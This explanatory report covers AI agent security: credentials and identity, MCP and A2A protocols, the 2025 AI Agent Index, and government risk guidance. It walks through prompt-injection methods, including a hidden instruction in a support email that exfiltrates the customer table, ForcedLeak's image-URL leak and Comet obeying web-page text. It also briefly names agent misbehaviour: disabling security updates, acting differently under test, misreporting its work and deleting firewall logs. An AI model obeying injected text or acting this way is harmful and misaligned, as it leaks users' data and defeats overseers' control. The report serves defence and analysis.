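# The security of deployed AI agents: vendors, risks, access to data, and the evidence

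## How an AI agent gets access to data and systems

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, pay the refund and write to the customer. To do this, the agent needs accounts, credentials and permission to use the shop's systems, as an employee would. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, code repositories and payment systems, and much of the security of these agents depends on what their access permits when the model makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it.

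Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, but an agent's next step depends on a model's output. That output can differ between two runs on the same input, and it also depends on the text the model has just read. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) write in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that the autonomy and power that make an agent useful also raise its risk.

### The parts of an agent

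*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model chooses what to do, but it only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. An ordinary program, the runtime, feeds the model its input and acts on its output. Instructions from the developer or owner set out what the agent is for and what it should avoid. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as reading a file or querying a database, each with a description for the model to read. Memory is text that the runtime saves from one task to use in later ones. A trigger starts the work. It can be a message from a user, a notice from another program, or a timer, in which case the agent may run with nobody watching.

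Pirch and colleagues illustrate the loop with a request to record next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. A gateway receives the request and checks that the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The runtime then assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, relevant memories (such as the user's location), descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, the conversation so far, and the new request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs structured text that names the weather tool and its arguments. The runtime parses that text, calls the tool, appends the forecast to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then names the spreadsheet tool, and the runtime writes the file and appends the result. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. The user then receives a closing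 message.

The runtime makes the tool calls, so any limit that has to hold must be built into the runtime or the systems it calls. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, and later text in the model's context can override it. Skills, which are files that describe how to reach a goal with the available tools, have a similar weakness. The model chooses the tools afresh each time, so the same skill can lead to different calls in a different context. The context also collects everything the tools return, so it can contain sensitive data that the user never sees on screen. Pirch and colleagues studied agents that people run on their own machines and extend freely, in the style of the open-source program OpenClaw. Hosted products restrict their tools more tightly but run the same kind of loop.

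### Four ways to hold access

When the runtime calls a tool that accesses another system, that system has to establish who is calling and what the caller may do, based on the credential the agent presents. Four kinds of credential are common, and one organisation may well use all of them. Telemetry from security vendors gives some idea of how much each kind is used.

Most employees will have used OAuth, the standard behind the screen where a person lets an application read their mail. The employee approves a set of scopes, such as reading and sending mail, and the mail service issues a token, which the agent's connector stores and presents with each call. The agent can do only what both the employee's own permissions and the approved scopes allow. The scopes tend to be broad, so a grant to read mail covers years of correspondence even when the task concerns one thread.

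When an employee lets an agent act through their account, services often record the agent's calls exactly as if the employee had made them, so nobody can later tell the two apart, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025). If the employee moves to another department, the agent's access changes with the employee's permissions, without anyone reviewing whether the agent should still have access. If the employee leaves, the agent's token works until it expires or someone revokes it. Many companies remove departing employees' access automatically with SCIM, a protocol that carries changes from the personnel system to connected applications, but a token for an application that isn't connected can keep working after the employee has left.

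An API key is a cruder method. It is a long secret string that gives any program that presents it access to a service. Someone creates the key and pastes it into the agent's settings. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes a common setup in which an operator puts the key in an environment variable, and the key limits which functions and data the agent can reach. The agent uses the same key for everyone, so an intern and a director get the same access. The log shows only the key or whoever created it, so if three scripts and an agent share one key, their calls look alike.

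A personal API key may stop working when its creator leaves, which also stops the agent that uses it. It may also keep working, because closing the person's login did not disable the key. A team's key keeps working, and the person who left may still have a copy, so the team has to replace it. Neither kind of key changes when someone changes roles. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), written with contributions from staff at Google, IBM, Cisco and other vendors, reserves API keys for simple, predictable, low-risk calls.

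A shared service account belongs to no person, and several programs log in to it. An agent that uses one gets all the account's permissions, which tend to accumulate because the account has to serve every program that uses it. A user with little access can then get information through the agent that they could not open directly. The log shows the account's name, but not which program acted or for whom. The account keeps working when employees leave or change roles, which appeals to the people who run such systems, but the agent also keeps its access after the last person who understood it has left. The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to eliminate shared accounts as an early step, but in the same document it allows a group of collaborating agents to share one if special hardware protects the keys and the company changes them regularly.

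The newest arrangement gives the agent an identity of its own in the company's directory. The Coalition then separates two sets of rights: a baseline that belongs to the agent, and rights that the agent exercises on behalf of a user. For the latter the token carries two names, the user's as subject and the agent's as actor, and the receiving system can check both. In the Coalition's worked example, an invoice agent may make a payment only if

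- the caller has the role of invoice agent and the user behind it is an accounts-payable analyst,
- the amount is at most 5,000 and the supplier is on the approved list, and
- a running risk score stays below 70.

The log can then record the agent, the user, the permission and the version of the policy that allowed the payment. If the analyst changes jobs, the second half of the first condition is no longer met, and the agent can no longer pay on that person's behalf. The agent keeps its baseline rights, so someone has to be responsible for them. To retire the agent itself, South recommends formally deleting its identity from every connected system, since revoking the current credential leaves that identity in place.

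Much of this is still a plan. Microsoft and Okta offer identity products for agents, but South found in late 2025 that different vendors' systems worked together only to a limited degree. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was a draft concept paper in February 2026. A March draft at the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols, also has the user delegate authority to the agent and keeps the user's details for access decisions and audit trails. These measures limit what a misled agent can do and make it possible to find out afterwards what it did, but they don't make the model harder to mislead.

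### Protocols for tools and for other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the application a person uses is the host, and it opens one client for each server. The host keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the context it needs, and has to enforce consent and access rules because the protocol cannot. The client connects to the server, and the server connects separately to the database or mail system behind it. For the first connection, the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules of March 2025 made authorization optional, recommended OAuth for remote servers, and had local servers take their credentials from the machine they run on. The specification does not cover the second connection, as Stack Overflow stresses. A company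 can therefore check every user at the server and still have that server query the database with one powerful key for all users. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of July 2026 tightened several of the OAuth checks. The protocol's maintainers count close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits, though this measures developers' interest more than the use of agents.

Agent-to-agent protocols let one agent hand a task to another. The main one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organisations now support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card, a file at a fixed web address that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and follows its progress. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that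 the receiving agent is opaque, meaning that the sender sees the card and the state of the task but not the other agent's tools, memory or model. The sender's owner therefore cannot tell from the protocol where the data in the task went next. According to the A2A documentation, the two sides arrange credentials outside the protocol, and the receiving server checks them. The specification leaves open how far the resulting permission extends, how long it lasts and how to revoke it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. AGNTCY presents its own identity system as part of the answer. When a task passes through a chain of agents, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends that permissions shrink at every step, and that revoking permission at one step also revoke it at all later steps.

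### Why outside text can steer an agent

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to agents in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They define *T_q* as the smallest set of actions, including the arguments of each call, that fulfils a user's request *q*, and they count any action outside *T_q* as privilege escalation. An agent can therefore overstep while using only permissions it was given. If the request was to summarise a message, forwarding the message is privilege escalation even if the agent is allowed to send mail. But nobody knows *T_q* in advance, so an administrator who sets up a general assistant has to grant enough access for every task it might receive, and any given task needs only a small part of it. Díaz and colleagues therefore want permissions that change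 with the task, so that an agent busy with creative writing, for example, cannot delete files.

An agent with more permissions than it needs is exposed to an old kind of attack, the confused deputy, in which a party with lower privileges induces a program with higher privileges to misuse them. Ji and colleagues give the example of a phone app that isn't allowed to read the user's location but gets it through the system's settings app, which is. With agents, the low-privilege party may be another agent that sends a message, or a person whose words the agent reads. In a smart home that Ji and colleagues built, one agent can both read out guests' messages and open the front door. Guests may leave messages but may not open the door, so a guest who wants to get in has to get the agent to open it.

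The usual attack is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect when the text is hidden in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named it after SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to say something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two may overlook the risk to their own customers' data because they think prompt injection only embarrasses the model vendor.

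Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database accepts the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, but a language model receives everything through one. The runtime joins the owner's instructions, the user's request and the content of the web page into a single sequence, which the model continues. Developers can mark each part and train the model to give some parts more weight, but this only changes how likely the model is to follow each part. Díaz and colleagues write that current designs provide no rigorous separation between instructions and outside content, and that the loop worsens the problem because each round brings in new text. An injection that reaches the agent's memory can also affect later tasks unrelated to the original document. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same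 context.

Agents now resist prompt injection much better than they did. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent. The attempts covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with about ten attempts at each. The result is good evidence about those scenarios, but a real attacker can write others, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He did not see how to stop an attack in which a software package's documentation says to run a malicious helper program before the tests. That instruction looks like ordinary documentation, and an agent that refused all such instructions could not do its work.

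### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison bases his advice on the assumption that some injections will succeed. He names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data away. A single piece of text can then make the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the conditions prevents this theft, although an agent that cannot send data out may still fetch it.

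The conditions are easy to meet by accident. A mail tool can meet all of them, since an inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the tool may also be able to send messages. Ways to send data out are just as common. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link for the user to click, because the address itself can contain the stolen data. He thinks MCP adds to the problem by encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. Each tool may be harmless alone, and none of the makers sees which tools a user has combined.

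He is sceptical of filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing until something passes. Removing one of the three conditions is the reliable fix, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which it was rolling out in June 2026 and which restricts outgoing network requests. OpenAI says injections can still get in and distort an answer, but have fewer ways to send data to the attacker.

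The argument covers theft, but not damage or mistakes that involve no attacker. If an agent can delete files or pay refunds, an injected instruction can do harm without any channel to the outside. As an example of a mistake, Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to "email Mike about the project update", picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material.

### A support agent, traced

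Take a company whose support agent reads incoming mail, can query the customer database and can send email. The Coalition for Secure AI has a close relative of it among its failure scenarios, a support agent that combines its tools in an unforeseen way and mails sensitive records out of the company. On an ordinary day the data flows like this:

1. A customer writes to ask where an order is. The message triggers the runtime, which places it in the list next to the company's instructions. *An outsider's text enters here.*
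2. The model names the database tool and gives the customer's email address as the argument.
3. The runtime queries the database with the agent's credential and appends the record. *Outsiders' text can enter here too*, because customers themselves filled in some of the fields, such as the delivery note.
4. The model names the email tool, with a recipient and the text of a reply.
5. The runtime sends the mail, and the data in it leaves the company.

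Now suppose that, below the question about the order, the message includes a claim that the auditors need a list of all customers, with an address to send it to. If the model follows this, it queries the whole table in step 2 and emails the result to the attacker in step 4. No password has leaked, and every access check has passed. How much the attacker gets depends on the agent's credential. A service account that can read everything exposes the data of all customers, while one support employee's OAuth grant exposes only what that employee can see.

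Without the database permission, the customer table is safe. The worst outcome is then a fraudulent email from the company's real address, with the attacker choosing the text and the recipient. The agent can still reach some private data, because the support mailbox contains other customers' emails. If the agent can search old mail, all three of Willison's conditions still hold on a smaller scale.

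An agent without permission to send email can still run the attacker's query, but the result stays inside the company. The worst outcome is that an employee sends a draft that is misleading or contains other people's data. The employee's review is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused. The company must also make sure the agent has no other way to send data out. Security researchers found such a way in a flaw known as ForcedLeak. They typed instructions into a public customer-enquiry form for Salesforce's software. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, its answer included an image whose web address carried customers' email addresses to the researchers' server.

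Without incoming mail, the agent acts only on what employees type, and an outsider can reach it only through text already in the database, as in ForcedLeak. If the company also removes the fields that customers fill in, the worst outcome is a mistake, such as emailing one customer's record to another, but the agent can no longer do much support work.

Narrowing the agent's permissions keeps it more useful than removing them. The runtime can take the customer's email address from the incoming message, let the database tool return only the record under that address, and let the email tool write only to that address. The model cannot change the address in either tool call. An attacker who writes from their own address can then get, at most, their own record. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the customer, not the attacker, receives an unexpected email, provided that the runtime ignores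 any separate reply address in the message. An attacker who controls the customer's mailbox could still get that customer's record. A customer who writes from a new address, or asks about a gift that someone else ordered, will have to wait for a person to help.

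## Who sells agents and what their documentation discloses

A company can set the recipient of an agent's emails in advance, as in the support example, only if it can change the runtime or the tools. Companies that buy their agents often can't. One vendor may have written the runtime, another may run the model, and a third may supply the connection to the mailbox. The buyer learns about these vendors' protections mainly from what they publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents and found much more information about their capabilities than about their safety.

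### Who controls each part, and who can see what

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the language model and usually run it on their own servers. Those servers receive the whole prompt at every turn of the agent's loop, including whatever the tools have returned, although a contract may limit what the developer keeps. How well an agent resists prompt injection depends largely on the model developer's work.

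Agent makers write the runtime and decide which tools the agent has, when it must ask the user and what the log records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell agents built on their own models, so they control both the model and the runtime. Most other makers outside China rent a model from one of these three.

Enterprise workflow platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Zapier, leave more of the design to the customer, who chooses the agent's trigger, tools and instructions, often by arranging boxes on a screen. The platform then runs the agent. The platform's maker knows the runtime but cannot foresee every use, and the customer, who knows what the agent is for and whose data it handles, cannot inspect the model.

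Connectors often involve other companies. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT connects to users' bank accounts through Plaid, a firm that links financial accounts to apps, and OpenAI's personal agent texts through Linq, a messaging provider. Both firms handle some of the user's data.

Several people can limit the same connection. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an organisation's administrator makes an app available to chosen users or roles, and that for most apps each user then signs in. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* adds that some apps can use a connection the administrator has set up. In that case, the user's own permissions may no longer limit what the agent can reach.

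Users can also decide when ChatGPT may read from an app or act in it. These settings do not change the access the connected service has granted, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. If a user sets ChatGPT to ask before sending mail, the connector's token may still allow sending, so the user relies on ChatGPT's runtime to stop and ask.

Identity vendors such as Microsoft and Okta issue and check credentials. They can record which agent logged in to which system, but usually not the text the agent read there. Some security vendors sell products that inspect the text as well. Multiverse Computing's *SentinelAI*, for example, inspects prompts and responses across all the models a customer uses. It runs inside the customer's own infrastructure, and its administrators can read much of what employees ask and what agents retrieve. Multiverse Computing says the product stops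 prompt injections before they reach the model, but Willison's objection to filters applies here too.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues, who work at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other universities, published the Index in February 2026. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, paid stipends to two of them. They used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They also compared their list with three existing ones and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. A product had to meet three conditions:

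- It had to be an agent in a fairly demanding sense. It could do most of a task by itself, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions.
- It had to have some weight in the market. One sign of this was enough: 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for an open-source project), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies.
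- It had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that people could use without software engineering skills.

The last condition excluded coding-only products such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stayed in because people can also use it for other work. Thirty products remained.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all. Each took a group of fields and filled them in for all 30 products, so the same person judged sandboxing, for instance, every time. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They also used a language model with web search to look for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand. The entries describe the products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

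The team used only public material, such as manuals, websites, demonstrations and policies. They sometimes opened an account to look at the interface, but they did not test how any agent behaved. An entry recording that an agent asks before it pays is therefore based on what the vendor has said, and the agent may not ask every time. The team gave the companies four weeks, from mid-December to mid-January, to correct the entries. About 23 per cent replied, and only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments.

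### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

Staufer and colleagues sorted the products by main use and rated their autonomy on a five-level scale that describes the user's role. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand. At level 2, they share the work. At level 3, the agent takes the initiative and consults the user. At level 4, it turns to the user only when it is blocked, and at level 5, the user can only watch.

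| | Chat agents | Browser agents | Enterprise agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Examples | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon | Copilot Studio, Agentforce, n8n |
| Usual start of a task | A user's message | A user's request | An event, such as a new email or a changed record |
| Usual autonomy | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 to 5 | Levels 3 to 5 in operation |
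| Typical actions | Using a range of tools; editing files and running commands in coding products | Clicking, typing and moving between pages | Updating records through connectors |
| Safety fields without information | 42 of 96 (44%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |

A product's level of autonomy can change with a setting. In planning mode, Claude Code works much like a chatbot, but if the user turns on automatic approval, it can take many steps without asking. Someone who approves Claude Code for a company because its default is cautious has therefore also approved a far more autonomous agent, unless the company can lock the setting.

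Enterprise agents change most between design and operation. While an employee is building one, the platform only assists, at level 1 or 2. Once the agent is running, an event can start it with nobody present on six of the platforms, including Copilot Studio, Google's Gemini Enterprise and n8n. If the event is an incoming email, an outsider can start the agent, as in the support example.

Agents also differ in when they ask for approval. Three coding tools ask before they edit files or run commands. Browser agents mostly ask only at steps such as logging in or paying. A check on payments does not stop an agent from leaking data through a web address. Five products, including ChatGPT Agent and Opera Neon, have a mode that lets the user watch critical actions as they happen.

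The team found a way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four others that can run by themselves: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment, which makes it disruptive to stop a single agent on suspicion alone. After stopping an agent, the customer needs a record of what it did. Ten products show detailed traces of their actions and six show a summary of the reasoning, but for many enterprise products it is unclear from the public material whether a customer can inspect a single run.

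Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, the open standard for connecting agents to tools. These include 12 of the 13 enterprise agents, according to the AI Agent Index website, and therefore 8 of the other 17 products. Customers can therefore extend most of the 30 products with tools that the vendor did not write, although many vendors promote their own connectors instead. Only six products, all enterprise platforms, support A2A, the protocol for handing tasks to other agents.

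### Security information in the documentation

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Staufer and colleagues found a description of sandboxing or a separate virtual machine for only 9 of the 30 products, mostly coding tools and browser agents. For 7 of the 13 enterprise platforms, they found descriptions of protections that the customer can switch on, but not of a sandbox. They found no protections against harmful actions for 9 products.

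Consumer products tend to have built-in protections. Eight of them limit what their tools may do, and seven have some defence against prompt injection. Platforms for building agents more often offer such defences as optional modules, so the employee who builds the agent has to know they exist and turn them on.

Information about testing is even scarcer. The team found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 products, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex had documented outside testing. Four products had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent and not just the model: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Much of an agent's risk depends on its tools, memory and approval rules, which tests of the model alone leave out.

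Enterprise vendors do publish certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and the team found at least one compliance standard for 25 of the 30 products. The auditors who issue these certificates examine how a company manages access, data and incidents, but they do not ordinarily test whether a hidden instruction in an email can mislead the company's agent.

The team found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, but for only 92 of the other 1,110, or about 8 per cent, so vendors disclosed far less about safety than about the rest of their products. The 135 overstates the gap somewhat, because the eight safety fields for each product include its scores on capability benchmarks and its known incidents, and some products may have no known incidents to record. Claude Code was the only product with an entry in all eight fields, including an espionage campaign listed as a known incident.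 Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had only one entry each.

### Three architectures compared

ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with its own browser and a terminal that has limited network access. It asks the user before sensitive steps such as a checkout. OpenAI makes the model and the runtime and can see how people use the product, so it can test nearly the whole system and has published a system card for it. The virtual computer keeps a misled agent away from the user's own machine but does not protect the accounts the user has connected. Staufer and colleagues point out that users may also fail to notice when a request leads to real actions, because they type questions and assignments into the same box.

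Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in agent. After the user makes a request, the agent works without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has, and the user can't easily intervene. Perplexity has published research on defences against prompt injection, but the team found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, no outside testing and no sandbox. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet could take commands from text on a web page, and that a prepared link could extract data from services the user had connected. Because Comet reads whatever is on the page, anyone who can publish a page, or in some cases a comment, can try to instruct it.

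HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, takes a third approach with Breeze. Its customers build agents by filling in templates and decide which actions need approval. Approval is the default, but an agent triggered by a change in the data can run in the background without it. Tool permissions and user roles limit what the agent can do, and it works mainly with HubSpot's databases and the customer's internal tools. Staufer and colleagues call this a natural sandbox that limits harm outside the company. That description fits best when none of the agent's tools can send messages to outsiders. Even then, customer records can contain text that outsiders typed, as the ForcedLeak case showed for Salesforce.

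Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, which HubSpot selects automatically. A customer's data can therefore pass through both HubSpot's runtime and OpenAI's model, but only the customer knows what the agent is supposed to do. HubSpot reports a penetration test by the firm PacketLabs but gives neither the method nor the results, so a buyer can't tell whether the testers tried to mislead an agent.

None of the three companies has much control over the outside tools and websites its agent uses. The people who run those websites also know little about the agents that visit them. Seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers that a site can check, and six look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a site can verify where they came from. Perplexity argues that assistants like its own "work just like a human assistant" and so need not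 follow the rules that websites set for automated crawlers. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Without a reliable signature, a shop investigating a disputed order can't easily tell whether the customer or an agent placed it.

### Dependence on three model families

Almost all the products rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Apart from these three developers, only Chinese companies in the Index run their own models. If one of the three raises prices, has an outage or releases a model version that is easier to mislead, it can affect many products at once. Nine enterprise products let customers choose among models from different developers. This makes switching easier, but two customers of the same product may have agents that respond differently to the same malicious email.

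Because much of the market relies on a few models, testers can cover it by studying those models. But a model's good results in one product carry over only partly to others. The Claude models that resisted every injection in the test Willison discussed were running in Anthropic's own coding agent, in its auto mode. Another company's product may use the same model with different tools and without that mode's checks. Staufer and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test agents with the tools those agents actually use.

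### What the Index leaves out

The researchers marked a field "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they could confirm that a feature was absent. Vendors may have good reasons to keep details of their defences from attackers, and large customers may receive test reports under a confidentiality agreement. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which is stronger than the method can support, because the researchers couldn't tell whether a developer had withheld the results of a safety test or never run one. A buyer who can't obtain a test report has the same difficulty.

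The selection also leaves out many agents that matter for security. Like GitHub Copilot, the coding agents Cursor and Devin were candidates but are not among the 30. Agents that companies build for internal use were ineligible, and OpenClaw, a self-run agent of the kind Pirch and colleagues studied, was not among the 95 candidates. Each product counts once, however many users it has, so the figures describe the products on sale and don't reflect how widely each is used. The team worked from documents in English and Mandarin and may have missed safety information in other languages.

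The figures do not show a trend either. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024, with 33 fields each. They found a formal safety policy for 13 systems and outside safety testing for 6. Half the products in the 2025 edition refer to a safety framework, but this higher share may reflect that edition's focus on large companies, since 18 of the 67 systems in the first edition came from universities. Only 9 of the 2025 edition's 45 fields are unchanged from the first. In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as its latest.

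### Personal agents in late 2026

In the Index, the main chat products carried out a set of actions and then waited for the next message. After the Index's cutoff, on 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files, according to its release notes for ChatGPT Business (2026). The agent can run on a schedule, respond to a trigger or watch for changes. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a conversation that receives new messages from a Slack channel. Events can therefore now trigger chat agents, as they already could enterprise agents. Anyone who can post in that Slack channel can put text in front of the model without the user typing anything.

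OpenAI went further on 29 September with Dots, agents that keep working between conversations. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and runs on the model GPT-6 Astra. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the Dot needs information about the user's purchases, must read the shop's website and must send something to the shop, which comes close to meeting Willison's three conditions for data theft.

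ChatGPT can also access more accounts than before. OpenAI added Apple's iCloud mail and calendar in October, and US users can link bank accounts and a credit report to its finance feature. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. A separate address could help recipients see that an agent wrote to them, but it could also let strangers write to the agent directly unless OpenAI restricts who may do so. OpenAI already restricts text messages, which a Dot can exchange only with its user.

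At first Dots were available only to some paying subscribers, and personal users needed a plan that started at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan, where they compete with Meta's agent Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In ChatGPT Enterprise, Dots were a trial feature in September that an administrator had to switch on, but since December they have been on by default. OpenAI's release notes from the launch to the end of October do not include the number of Dots users. OpenAI (2026) published some safety documentation on launch day, as an appendix about Dots in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

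Meta introduced Muse in September 2026. It runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark, rather than on one of the three model families that dominate the Index. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many use Muse regularly or have connected anything to it. As SiliconANGLE points out, Muse needs access to email, calendars, financial accounts, health and fitness apps and smart-home devices to do its work, which is far more than Facebook or Instagram can access.

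Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an unusually detailed set of protections for a consumer product. Each user's Muse agent runs on a separate virtual machine in the cloud. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve any Muse action before it reaches the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Muse asks for the user's approval before it sends an email or buys something. Users can see a record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and can choose whether it may send email or only read it.

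This design keeps the limits outside Muse's own model. But Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, and if a language model makes its decisions, an attacker can try to mislead Sentinel as well as Muse, though the attacker would have to get past both. Muse can also use stored passwords without seeing them, and it can pay with a one-time card number from Stripe's payment service Link. An injected instruction therefore can't make Muse reveal a password or the user's real card number. It could still lead Muse to misuse a connected account, and Sentinel or the user would have to notice.

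The virtual machine runs on Meta's infrastructure. Axios reports that Meta may by default use the queries people send to its models, though users can turn this off. Meta says it does not share conversations or data from the machine with its advertising systems. It plans a version in which only the user holds the encryption key, which would prevent Meta's staff, and anyone who broke into its servers, from reading the data on the machine. This would not stop prompt injection, because Muse would still have to read the user's mail.

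## What experts and security agencies list as the main risks

A vendor's documentation describes the protections of one product. To find out what those protections should guard against, security teams often use risk lists, which combine what specialists have seen, tested or think likely. Because these lists draw on expert judgement, they can include attacks that no one has suffered yet, but they also reflect what the specialists happen to study and sometimes what they sell.

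### Five categories from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from six government agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

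Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. An organisation may grant too much at the start, for instance by letting a calendar assistant read everyone's meetings. The agent may also inherit rights from a role set up for another purpose. Trust between agents spreads the problem, because an attacker who controls one agent can influence any other that accepts its messages unchecked. Privilege risks also include stolen keys.

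The agencies illustrate this category with an invented company whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers:

1. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, at launch.
2. Over time, other agents come to depend on the procurement agent's output, and nothing checks it.
3. An attacker takes over a tool that the procurement agent uses and that seemed to pose little risk.
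4. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent has the rights to carry them out, so it changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.
5. The logs record all this under the agent's trusted identity. The entries look legitimate, which delays detection.

The agent is a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker can trick into misusing its legitimate permissions. A company will struggle to protect every minor tool, but it can limit what an attacker gains by compromising one. The Coalition for Secure AI's invoice policy would do this by capping each payment and restricting which suppliers can be paid.

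Design and configuration risks come from how developers and administrators set up the system. One mistake is to check an agent's permissions at start-up and store the result, which lets the agent keep using permissions that should have expired. Others are outdated lists of allowed commands and weak separation between agents. In the agencies' scenario, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds another firm's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker who compromises the component uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

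Behaviour risks concern what the model does with its access. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart. It may also misread a vague request, act differently during a test or misreport what it has done. The agencies also discuss prompt injection under this heading. In their scenario, an agent that installs security patches can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee is outside the privileged IT group. The scenario fits equally well under privilege risks, since a check on the employee's own rights would have stopped the agent from deleting the logs.

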